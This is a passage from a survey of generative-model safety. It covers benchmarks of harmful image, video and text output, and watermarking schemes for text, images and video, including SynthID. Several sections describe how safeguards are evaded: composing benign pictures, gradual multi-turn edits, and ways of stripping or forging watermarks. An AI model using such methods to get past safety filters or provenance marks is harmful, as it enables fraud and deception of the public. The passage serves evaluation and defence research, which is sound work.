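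### Does the model recognise its own harmful output?

A model might produce a harmful picture because it doesn't recognise the harm, or it might recognise the harm and produce the picture anyway. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish these with a self-awareness score. They asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and compared the answer with the external judge's verdict. If $S_j$ is the model's verdict on output $j$ and $R_j$ is the judge's, the score over $N$ outputs is

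$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[S_j=R_j]$$

which is simply the share of outputs on which the two agree. Most of the leading models combined high risk ratings with scores of around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating but also a low self-awareness score, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between behaving safely and recognising harm.

The score supports little of that interpretation. If the judge finds 60% of a model's outputs harmful, the model could score 60% by calling everything unsafe. Labeling a harmless picture unsafe lowers the score as much as missing a harmful one. Separate rates for false alarms and missed harms would show which error the model is making.

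Other evidence suggests that models use some of the same internal signals for harm in text and in images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) made models refuse more often when shown unsafe images and videos by strengthening a direction in the models' activations computed from text alone. But those models take in images and answer in text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same direction could stop a model from generating an unsafe image.

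### Harmless parts and gradual edits

Some harmful images come from inputs that are harmless on their own. For example, combining a portrait of a politician with a photograph of an arrest could create false evidence of a crime. A series of small edits can also produce a harmful image, even if no single edit looks alarming. A filter that checks each picture or instruction separately can miss both.

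UniSAFE's comparison among image tasks is stronger evidence than its comparison of text with images, because all four image tasks use the same targets. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.4% of the time with a written request and 34.8% when the case combined two pictures. For Gemini, combining pictures made almost no difference (43.5% against 44.0%), but four-turn editing raised the rate to 53.9%. The way the cases were built may have raised Gemini's rates for editing and composition. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image created the input pictures, and Lee and colleagues dropped any case in which it refused, so the remaining inputs had already passed Gemini's own safeguards.

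Combining inputs can also defeat safeguards on text output. GPT-5's rate for text output rose from 6.2% to 12.7% when the request was split between a picture and a question. Part of the weakness seems to be in how a product checks several inputs together, whatever the output type. UniSAFE has no multi-turn text task, so it can't show whether gradual escalation works better for eliciting images than text.

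OpenAI has since changed its filters, which now analyse input images and prompts together to look for malicious edits, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

### When a weak model looks safe

OmniGen2 appears to become safer as the tasks get harder, with its rate of harmful output falling to 17.4% in four-turn editing. It has no safeguards that would explain this. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often misunderstand complicated instructions and produce something unrelated, which is usually harmless. On average, open models produced harmful output in 27.6% of composition cases, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial products.

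Show-o, an older open model, had an attack success rate of exactly 0% on image-to-text cases and an average risk rating of exactly 1, so it never refused and never produced anything harmful. It probably couldn't read the words in the pictures. Its successor, Show-o2, uses a much stronger language model, and attacks that made written requests for text succeeded 54.1% of the time, up from 15.5% with Show-o.

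There is only thin evidence that more capable models are less safe in general. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between drawing ability and harmful image output across four models, but the image rates printed in the same comparison give a correlation of about −0.28. Four models are too few to settle the question, and GPT-5 is both the most capable and the safest of the group.

### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

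Image safety tests have traditionally checked for nudity, gore and hateful symbols. Newer generators can also produce legible documents, diagrams and fake screenshots, which can help someone commit fraud or follow a dangerous procedure even when they contain nothing shocking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this functional visual harm. They sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 recent generators, including GPT Image 2, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and several versions of Google's Nano Banana.

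The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%. Three multimodal judges rated how fully each image realised the harmful purpose on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. The images scored somewhat lower on usability, especially those of fabricated evidence, which averaged 3.57. On 300 images that people also rated, the judges' scores differed from the human ratings by 0.2 to 0.35 points on average.

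GPT Image 2's results don't necessarily contradict the 99% safe outputs that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI used its own policy and its own prompts, which covered all its safety categories, while Zhu and colleagues focused on harms that an image filter is likely to miss. ChatGPT may also have different safeguards from the model that outside developers use.

Zhu and colleagues tested five existing detectors on 500 of these generated images, all of which people had confirmed as harmful. The detectors recognised between 1.6% and 44% of them. LlavaGuard, which labelled the images in *No Safe Dose*, was the weakest. A new method asks a general multimodal model specific questions about what the picture could be used for. With GPT-5.4 answering, it found 90.8% of the harmful images and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless ones. But its questions cover the same five types of harm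 as the benchmark, so it may do less well on other types.

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.5 show a milder version of this pattern. Among requests that did not lead to a safe image, the safeguards blocked more than 99% of the sexual ones and about 78% of those involving violent or nonviolent wrongdoing. Of all wrongdoing requests, 2.86% led to a harmful image that the user would have seen, compared with 1.09% of requests overall. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on this test after 0.9% on the earlier one, so these rates depend on the prompts and the grading as well as on the product. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

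Zhu and colleagues had five people compare 100 of the generated images with text versions, and they rated the images as more helpful for the harmful purpose in all five categories. The difference was largest for fabricated evidence and fake interfaces, where much of the deception depends on appearance. The researchers didn't send the same requests to chatbots, so we can't tell from their study whether a chatbot would have refused more of them.

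Generators that followed prompts better also produced more harmful pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 models. This is close to true by definition, because every prompt asked for something harmful and the same judges scored both qualities. It does confirm that the generators, which rarely refused, had no safety training of the kind seen in thinking mode, because a model that quietly replaced the harmful content would have scored lower on both.

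Developers can also reuse text tests to measure an image generator's knowledge. For Images 2.5, OpenAI took questions from its language-model tests of dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and prompted the model to draw its reasoning and final answer as an image. Graders marked the answers by the usual criteria. Images 2.5 didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either area. OpenAI still applies the stricter biological safeguards it used for Images 2.0 after an expert found that a few of that model's pictures were accurate enough to potentially help a novice.

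### Video and the problem of time

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, tested video generators for twelve kinds of harm, including the "temporal risk" that harmless frames add up to a harmful clip. Their 4,400 prompts came from real users, GPT-4 and existing attack methods. GPT-4 judged one frame per second of each clip, and at least three of 60 volunteers watched the whole clip. The volunteers' verdicts on two of the twelve harms show how much the results depended on filters and ability:

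| Generator | Safety filter | Gore | Temporal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompts only | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Gen2 | Videos only | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Prompts and videos | 24.3% | 3.5% |
| Open-Sora | None | 61.8% | 3.2% |

The two generators with a filter on the finished video produced much less gore. But Open-Sora, which had no filter at all, almost never produced videos with temporal risk. Miao and colleagues attribute this to limited ability, since only Pika could reliably show one thing changing into another. All four generators are now long out of date, and today's are much better at continuous action, so this limitation probably no longer offers any protection.

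GPT-4's verdicts generally agreed with the volunteers' (average correlation 0.83), but less so for disturbing content (0.60). Miao and colleagues argue that one frame per second was enough because scenes in these clips changed slowly, but this argument weakens as video improves. Sampling at that rate would miss a harmful image lasting a quarter of a second about three times in four, and would provide only about three frames from which to work out the order of events in a three-second clip.

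Newer video generators also accept a starting picture, so the problem of combined inputs applies to them too. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests five such generators on 392 pairs of prompts and starting frames, and again finds a trade-off between video quality and safety. As with still-image models, part of the trade-off may arise because poor generators fail to carry out harmful requests.

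## Watermarks for text, images and video

A watermark is hidden in the output itself and travels with it as people copy it from site to site. Fake photographs often do their harm at this stage, after filters have checked the output and the user has seen it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word to thirteenth-century Italy, where the wire mesh in a papermaker's mould left a pattern that showed when someone held the sheet up to the light. Digital watermarks followed in the early 1990s, when the internet made copying easy.

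Generative models allow a new kind of mark because they already make random choices when they pick tokens or draw the starting noise. A developer can replace some of this randomness with numbers computed from a secret key. The output looks ordinary, but a detector with the key can test whether the choices match those numbers more often than they would by chance. According to *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), researchers first marked outputs during generation in image generators and later adapted the idea to language models.

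A watermark detector finds only marks made with its own key. It doesn't test whether something looks machine-made, so it can't recognise the output of a generator that adds no mark.

### Marking text through the choice of words

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known method for text in 2023. Before each new token, a program uses the secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The model then adds a constant $\delta$ to the raw score $\ell$ of every green token, so that the probability of a green token $k$ becomes

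$$p_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k+\delta}}{\sum_{i\in\text{green}}e^{\ell_i+\delta}+\sum_{i\in\text{red}}e^{\ell_i}}$$

If the green tokens together had a probability of 50% before, $\delta=2$ raises it to 88%. To check a text, the detector recreates the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the language model, so checking is cheap. (A model that generates tokens out of order needs a different rule, because the previous token may not exist yet.)

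The green list makes some words likelier than the model intended, which can lower the quality of the text. Distortion-free sampling avoids this. In a version that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number $r_k$ between 0 and 1 for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The model then outputs the token with the largest value of

$$r_k^{1/p_k}$$

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.75 and token B has a probability of 0.25. If their numbers are 0.6 and 0.3, the values are 0.51 and 0.01, so the model outputs A. If their numbers are 0.4 and 0.9, the values are 0.29 and 0.66, so the model outputs B even though it is less likely.

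Over all possible keys, each token still wins with exactly its original probability, because $-\log(r_k)/p_k$ behaves like a random waiting time with rate $p_k$, and the shortest of these waiting times belongs to token $k$ with probability $p_k$. But the winning tokens tend to have high numbers. In unmarked text the numbers average 0.5, while a winning token of probability $p$ has an average number of $1/(1+p)$. This average is 0.91 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.503 for one with a probability of 99%.

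The term "distortion-free" applies only to a single answer. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same numbers, so a simple version of the method would answer a repeated question in the same words.

### Marking images through the noise or the decoder

In a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, all the randomness comes from the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Gaussian Shading, a watermarking method for images, uses secret bits to set the signs. It draws a number from the positive half of the usual bell curve for a bit of 1, and from the negative half for a bit of 0. If the bits look random, so does the noise, and the picture is as good as one without a watermark. *SKeDA* (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method for video.

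To find the mark, the detector compresses the picture back into a latent and runs the deterministic sampler in reverse, from image to noise. The reversal is approximate because the detector usually doesn't have the prompt and the picture may have lost detail, so it recovers some signs incorrectly. It also has to run the denoising network many times, which makes checking an image far slower than counting green tokens.

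Another approach trains the mark into the image generator's decoder. Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the decoder until a separate network can read a fixed string of bits from every picture the decoder produces. Marking then takes no extra computation, and reading the mark takes one pass through the reading network. The method adds a small, learned change to the pixels instead of replacing any randomness. This works for images because many of their values can shift slightly without anyone noticing, whereas changing a token in text changes a word.

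### How much evidence an output can carry

Green lists and noise signs allow the same statistical test. If the content is unmarked, each of $n$ positions has an even chance of matching the key (when the green list holds half the vocabulary). With $m$ matches, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

$$z=\frac{m-n/2}{\sqrt n/2}$$

A text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it contains 130, $z$ is $30/7.07$, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

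For an image with 16,384 signs, chance gives 8,192 matches with a standard deviation of 64. If 60% of the signs match, there are about 9,830 matches and $z$ is about 26. The proportion is lower than in the text, where it was 65%, but the evidence is much stronger:

| Output | Positions | Share matching | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 50 | 65% | 2.1 |
| Longer text | 200 | 65% | 4.2 |
| Image | 16,384 | 51.7% | 4.2 |
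| Image | 16,384 | 60% | 26 |

If the share of matches stays fixed, $z$ grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling $z$ takes four times as many tokens. A threshold low enough to flag the short text in the first row would also flag about one in 60 unwatermarked texts.

Predictable text is an even bigger problem than short text. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly over both lists, then with $\delta=2$ it still nearly always outputs that token, which is green only half the time. The share of green tokens averages 51.8%, so 200 tokens give a $z$ of about 0.5, and reaching 4.2 would take almost 15,000 tokens. Computer code, quotations and short factual answers are often this predictable. Distortion-free sampling has the same weakness, because a token with a probability of 99% is nearly always chosen whatever its number is.

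In an image generator, by contrast, the prompt doesn't reduce the starting noise available for the watermark. A request for a plain white cup leaves the signs of as many noise values free to carry the watermark as a request for a crowded street. The evidence is limited by how many of those signs the detector can recover.

These calculations assume that each token is randomly green or red, independent of the others. Repeated phrases break that assumption because they produce the same green and red tokens each time. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe Google's image watermark in *SynthID-Image*. They warn that false positive rates derived from such assumptions have proved misleading, so they measure the rate on large sets of unmarked images instead.

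Most image methods use the spare evidence to carry a message, such as the identity of the user. With a 256-bit message and 16,384 signs, the generator can repeat each bit 64 times. If the detector reads each copy correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over the 64 copies recovers the bit about 95% of the time.

### One code for text and images

If every picture starts from the same fixed pattern of signs, the pictures vary less, and someone who collects enough of them might notice the pattern. A new random pattern for each picture would solve both problems, but the detector would have no fixed pattern to check for.

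Pseudorandom error-correcting codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024, can solve this problem. The key defines a huge set of bit strings called codewords, and the generator picks a new one each time. A detector with the key can recognise a codeword even after some of its bits have changed, but nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish a codeword from random bits.

One way to build such a code is to hide relationships between the bits. The key lists small groups of positions, and in every codeword each group contains an even number of ones. In a random string, only half the groups pass this check. If editing flips each bit with probability $e$, a group of $t$ bits passes with probability

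$$\frac{1+(1-2e)^t}{2}$$

For groups of three, that is 76% when 10% of the bits are wrong and 50.4% when 40% are wrong. At the 40% error rate, even 10,000 groups would give a $z$ of only about 0.8, whereas a fixed pattern gave a $z$ of 26 in the example above. Using a fresh, unrecognisable pattern every time therefore makes the watermark a good deal less robust, though real decoders recover some of the lost robustness by giving more weight to the noise values they can read most clearly.

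To use the code on text, Christ and Gunn treat the text as a string of bits. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the next bit is 1, and take a case where $p$ is at least one half. If the code bit is 1, the model outputs 1. If the code bit is 0, it outputs 1 with probability $2p-1$. Since the code bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2p-1)=p$$

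exactly as the model intended. The case where $p$ is below one half mirrors this one. The output agrees with the code bit with probability $\tfrac12+\min(p,1-p)$, which is 100% when the two values are equally likely, 60% when $p=0.9$ and 51% when $p=0.99$. Predictable text therefore damages the codeword before anyone has edited it.

Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song adapted the code to images in 2025 by using its bits to set the signs of the starting noise. Each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the noise can match the code exactly. Errors arise only later, when the image is edited or the starting noise is imperfectly recovered from it. The code works the same way in text, but many of the errors there come from the model's certainty about the next token.

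### Missing frames, compression and flicker

A video has more room for a watermark than an image does, since every frame can carry it. But if Gaussian Shading is extended in the obvious way, by giving each frame its own secret sequence of bits, deleting a frame can make the watermark undetectable. The detector then applies the wrong sequence to every frame after the deleted one.

SKeDA, a system by Yang and colleagues, derives every frame's bit sequence from a single one by rearranging its bits. It can then pool evidence from the frames without relying on their exact order, and it gives more weight to frames that resemble the rest of the clip. This weighting raised the average share of correctly recovered bits from 94.3% to 98.5% across a range of changes to the video.

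*VidStamp* (Teymoorianfard, Ma and Houmansadr, 2025) extends Stable Signature to video by fine-tuning a video generator's decoder so that each of 16 frames carries its own 48-bit message. The decoder first trains on unrelated photographs treated as frames of one video, which teaches it to keep the messages separate. It then trains on generated videos to restore smooth motion.

The table shows the share of message bits that each system recovered. SKeDA carried 256 bits per clip and VidStamp 768. The two evaluations used different generators and settings, so small differences between the columns mean little.

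| Change to the video | SKeDA | VidStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Half the frames dropped | 99.9% | not tested |
| Cropping | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| Added noise | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary compression | 96.9% | 85.5% |
| Very strong compression | 81.1% | not tested |
| Resizing | not tested | 61.4% |
| Rotation by 25 degrees | not tested | 60.8% |

Ordinary compression means MPEG-4 for VidStamp and, for SKeDA, H.264 at a setting that shrinks the file to 8.3% of its original size. The very strong setting shrinks the file to 1.8%, and the best rival that Yang and colleagues tested recovered 74.7% of its watermark bits at that setting.

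A low share of correct bits can still be strong evidence that a mark exists. The probability that unmarked content would match at least a share $a$ of $L$ bits by luck is

$$P=\sum_{k=\lceil aL\rceil}^{L}\binom{L}{k}\,2^{-L}$$

Under the strongest compression, about 207 of SKeDA's 256 bits match, almost ten standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance. But about 49 bits are wrong, so the detector can't read a user's identity directly from the bits and has to find the closest match among known identities.

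VidStamp's result after resizing is similar. Across the whole clip, the probability of getting so many matches by chance is still around one in ten billion. But in a single frame, only about 29 of the 48 bits (61%) match, close to the 24 expected by chance, so the detector can no longer tell the frames apart. After a 90-degree rotation, the bits match no better than chance.

A detector that can read the frame messages can also use them to find tampering. VidStamp compares each frame's message with the 16 original messages and treats a frame that matches none of them as an insertion. With one frame removed, it assigned 95.9% of the remaining frames to their correct positions. It was about as accurate when a frame was inserted or two frames were swapped.

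The watermark must also not make the video flicker. SKeDA's rearrangements give each frame different starting noise, while VidStamp relies on its second training stage to prevent this. On the video benchmark VBench, VidStamp scored 0.961 for smooth motion and 0.836 for overall quality, compared with 0.964 and 0.838 for the unmarked generator. SKeDA can give every clip a new message, but a VidStamp decoder always writes the messages it learned in training, so identifying individual users with VidStamp would require tuning a separate decoder for each.

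### Paraphrased text and redrawn pictures

Text watermarks depend on the exact words, so rewriting weakens them. With a green list, replacing one word disturbs two positions, because each word also determines the green list for the next. If a rewrite disturbs half the positions in the earlier 200-token example, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115 and $z$ falls from 4.2 to 2.1. A translation replaces every token, which removes the watermark.

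One defence is to tie the mark to words that a rewrite is likely to keep. *VLA-Mark* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for text that a model writes about a picture. It ranks the vocabulary by how closely each word fits the picture and always puts the top words on the green list, so "trail" stays green in a description of a hiking trail. It protects the most words, up to a tenth of the vocabulary, when the model is most certain of its next token. The paper reports 96.1% resilience to paraphrasing, synonyms and similar edits. However, its main measure averages over all possible detection thresholds, and Gowal and colleagues found that such averages are a poor measure of detection at the very low false positive rates a real service needs. A person describing the same picture would also use many of the protected words.

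The nearest image equivalent of paraphrasing text is regeneration, in which another generator redraws the picture with the same content. Regeneration tends to replace the fine detail that stores watermarks added to the pixels. Geometric changes such as cropping, resizing and rotation keep most of that detail but move it, so a detector that reads each bit from a fixed position reads the wrong part of the image.

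Francati and colleagues tested an ordinary crop and resize on the image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song. The edit left the picture visually intact but flipped about half of the recovered signs, and the decoder consistently failed to find the codeword. They conclude that image watermarks are especially fragile, because removing a text watermark usually takes extensive edits that change the content, while a routine edit can erase an image watermark without visibly changing the picture.

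Their experiment covers a single scheme, and other evidence suggests the conclusion is too broad. Gowal and colleagues compared eight image watermarks on geometric changes at their strongest settings, with each detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google's own system, whose training included random changes to the marked images, had a detection rate of 99.97%. The other systems ranged from about 15% for StegaStamp to 76% for the best of them. Geometric changes are therefore a serious weakness of patterns tied to fixed positions, but training can make a detector robust to them.

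### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, gives the most general argument that no watermark can resist removal. A detector with few false positives can flag only a small part of all the possible answers to a prompt that are as good as the marked one. Without the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works, an attacker can make small random changes to the marked answer, keeping each one only if the quality hasn't dropped. After enough changes, the result resembles a random choice from all the good answers, so the detector probably won't flag it.

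The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The attacker can tell whether a changed output is still good.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality.
- A chain of such changes can lead from the marked output to most other good ones.

Better AI models make the first two easier to satisfy, and the argument applies to both text and images. But it doesn't establish how many changes the attacker needs. Quality can also be hard to judge reliably. In a long report, for example, a small change on one page can contradict another page.

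Francati and colleagues look for an exact limit instead. They study watermarks that reduce to a code, in which each symbol comes from an alphabet of size $q$, and an attacker who changes each symbol independently. No detector can be reliable once the attacker can change more than a share

$$\alpha^*=1-\frac1q$$

of the symbols. For bits, the limit is one half, and for an alphabet of four symbols it is three quarters.

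The limit exists because an attacker can replace every symbol with a random one. A share $1/q$ of the replacements happen to equal the original, so the share that changes is $1-1/q$. The result is random and contains no trace of the codeword, so a detector that flagged it would also have to flag unmarked random content. Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much, because a detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings would still miss about half of the outputs altered beyond the limit.

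This result is stronger than the 2023 argument in one way, because it needs no judge of quality and the attacker doesn't coordinate the changes. It is also narrower, because it counts errors in the symbols as the detector reads them, and a crop produces those errors by moving the pattern without destroying it. A detector that first worked out how the picture was cropped could put the signs back in place and might find far fewer errors. Francati and colleagues also prove that some codes work at any error rate below the limit, so their paper is partly good news for watermarking. They suggest that going beyond the limit would require marks tied to the meaning or structure of the content.

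Developers mostly reply that a watermark can be useful without being unbreakable. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They train their system to resist only attackers with limited information and computing power. This seems reasonable for the many people who share pictures without trying to hide their origin. A skilled attacker may not need to remove a watermark, since open models that don't add one are easy to download.

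The absence of a watermark therefore proves very little. A watermark is better evidence, but only if it is hard to forge. Otherwise, someone could add a company's watermark to a genuine photograph and make people dismiss the photograph as fake.

### SynthID: one name, several methods

The largest deployment is SynthID, which *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a family of Google DeepMind systems for images, video, audio and text. Google DeepMind extended the name to synthetic biology in September 2026, as announced in *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026).

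The text and image versions serve the same purpose but work differently. The text version, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the usual random choice of each token with a knockout tournament. The language model draws several candidate tokens from its own probabilities, and they compete in pairs. The candidate with the higher secret score wins each match, and the final winner becomes the next token. As with Aaronson's method, the chosen tokens have unusually high scores, and one version of the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average.

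The image version adds its mark after the picture is finished. It trains two networks together, an encoder $f$ that marks an image $x$ and a decoder $g$ that looks for the mark after a random edit $\tau$:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises both missed marks and false alarms, and the limit $\varepsilon$ on the visible difference $d$ keeps the mark hidden.

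Gowal and colleagues chose this approach mainly for practical reasons. Google has many image generators and replaces them often. A mark in the starting noise or the decoder would tie the detector to one generator, while a separate encoder can mark the output of all of them. Checking is also faster without running the sampler in reverse, which matters because they expect to check images far more often than they mark them. However, the encoder slightly changes every picture and requires some extra computation. Before accepting a new version, the team usually wanted its own members, who knew what to look for, to pick the marked image from a pair no more than 40% to 60% of the time.

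Still images have the most complete published results. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant for Google's partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the edits varied at random and 99.72% at the strongest settings. The next best system detected 90.6% and 83.4%. SynthID-O did worst on combinations of edits at full strength, where it detected 98.1%. Google ran these tests itself, and they cover ordinary editing, not deliberate attacks.

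That paper has no comparable figure for video, although Google uses SynthID on video too. A single detection rate for text would mean little, because it would depend on the length and predictability of the test passages. Google DeepMind tested quality on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot and found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally well.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site accepts images, video and audio, but not text. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and its checks in Search, the Gemini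 app and Chrome were handling over a million requests a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so a service of this size probably needs a stricter threshold than the one in the published tests.

A public detector also lets attackers check whether an edit has removed the mark. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of checks as one protection. The new site requires users to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, criticises this requirement as an obstacle for the public, but it may make such limits easier to enforce.

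A positive watermark check doesn't show whether AI made the whole file or only edited it. If the check is negative, the file may still have come from a generator outside the scheme. Meta, for instance, runs a separate checker for its own images. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July that this checker missed some of them after cropping.

Text watermarking is further behind. OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text the same week Google opened its detector, and Simons reports that Anthropic's Claude can now mark its text too. But there is still no shared public detector for text like the one for images and video.

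## Diffusion language models and autoregressive image generators

Diffusion language models produce text by a kind of denoising, and autoregressive image generators produce images one token at a time. Both help separate the effects of modality from those of architecture.

| | Token by token | By diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3 and most chatbots | LLaDA, Dream |
| Images | LlamaGen, Janus-Pro | Stable Diffusion, FLUX |

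If text diffusion models have the same trouble as image diffusion models, and autoregressive image generators don't, the trouble probably comes from diffusion rather than from images.

### How the two families generate

Lamba and colleagues explain that early text diffusion models added noise to the vectors that represent words. LLaDA and Dream, two open models with seven to eight billion parameters, mask tokens instead. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens. To generate text, the model starts with a block of masks. In each pass, the network uses the whole block to compute probabilities for every masked position. The sampler draws a candidate for each position, typically keeps those with the highest confidence, and masks the rest again, so later words in a sentence can appear before earlier ones.

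LlamaGen is an autoregressive image generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a grid and replaces each cell with the closest of 16,384 learned patterns. A network built like the language model Llama predicts these patterns one at a time, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

### Preference tuning for text diffusion

LlamaGen assigns an exact probability to a sequence of image tokens. LLaDA can't readily do the same for a sentence, because the sampler could have filled in the words in many different orders, and the sentence's probability is a sum over all of them. Ten words filled in one at a time have 3,628,800 possible orders. The same problem arises when DPO is applied to image diffusion, where many denoising paths lead to one picture.

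The usual answer is also the same. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, replace the log-probability with a lower bound:

$$B_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t,c)\Big]\le\log p_\theta(x\mid c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the answer with a random share $t$ of its tokens masked. The DPO margin then becomes

$$m=\beta\Big[\big(B_\theta(x^+)-B_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big)-\big(B_\theta(x^-)-B_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big)\Big]$$

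which has the same form as the margin for images, with the bound in place of the denoising error.

Training estimates each bound from a few random masks, so the estimates are noisy. Suppose one mask hides half the words in an answer and their log-probabilities add up to −6, which gives an estimate of −12. Another mask might hide an easier half whose log-probabilities add up to −2, which gives −4 for the same answer. Noise this large can hide the difference that DPO measures. It also biases the loss, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the margin.

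Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise in three ways. They use eight masked copies of each answer, mask each copy at its own level, and run the tuned and frozen models on the same copies. The variance of the estimated margin was 44.0 with one copy and 1.0 with eight. Averaging alone should cut it only eightfold, so something else must have differed between the runs. Sharing the copies had a far larger effect. With four copies, the variance was 2.2 when the two models shared them and 2,183.7 when they didn't. Diffusion-DPO already does the equivalent by running both networks on the same noisy image.

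Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 78.6 to 83.3, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 62.2 to 66.2. Some of the gain may come from imitation, because they replaced some answers in the data with the output of more advanced models. The noise affected the final model less than the variances suggest. Without shared copies, the GSM8K score fell only from 82.8 to 82.0, and the score on one test of chat quality improved.

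Reinforcement learning methods for text diffusion fall into the same two groups as those for images. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes some methods that mask the finished text at random and use the bound on its probability, and others that follow the sampler and compute the probability of each step. In text diffusion, each step includes choosing which positions to fill, and accounting for this choice greatly improved results. Choi and colleagues divide image methods in the same way.

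The bound is now practical for both text and images. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) used it to scale up reinforcement learning for text diffusion by computing it for many blocks of text in parallel. For images, *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a bound-based method reached 0.95 on GenEval, a test of object composition, about 4.7 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. With a random sampler it was only 1.24 times as fast, so most of the speedup seems to come from the deterministic sampler that the bound allows. However, *GDSD* (2026) warns that the bias in bound-based estimates can make the training of text diffusion models collapse.

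### GRPO on image tokens

Autoregressive image generators need none of this. *AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the language-model version of GRPO to LlamaGen, with the same per-token probability ratio, clipping rule and kind of drift penalty. Only the rewards were specific to images. The largest text-to-image model's average score from ImageReward, a preference model not used in training, rose from −1.78 to −0.71. Its GenEval score rose only from 0.306 to 0.324, but the training didn't reward the skills that GenEval tests.

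A stronger generator gained more when the reward matched the test. In *STAGE*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro-7B with GenEval's own rules as the reward, and ordinary GRPO raised its GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86.

LlamaGen also uses classifier-free guidance, so guidance isn't unique to diffusion. But LlamaGen applies it to the raw scores for the next token. The guided scores still convert into probabilities that add up to one, so one can compute the exact probability of a guided image.

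Reward training still had its usual side effects. When Yuan and colleagues trained a small LlamaGen model to draw ImageNet classes, its images covered less of the variety in real photographs. The measure of this coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with the drift penalty and to 0.32 without it. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse, so the team used versions from early in training.

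Ma and colleagues found a further problem, which they attribute to the nature of images. Pictures generated from the same prompt often have nearly identical backgrounds. If the prompt asks for two apples on a white table, one picture might show two apples and another three. GRPO makes every token in the first picture more likely and every token in the second less likely, so the white table they share receives conflicting updates. Different tokens can also represent almost the same patch of white, so it is easy to miss the conflict when comparing token numbers.

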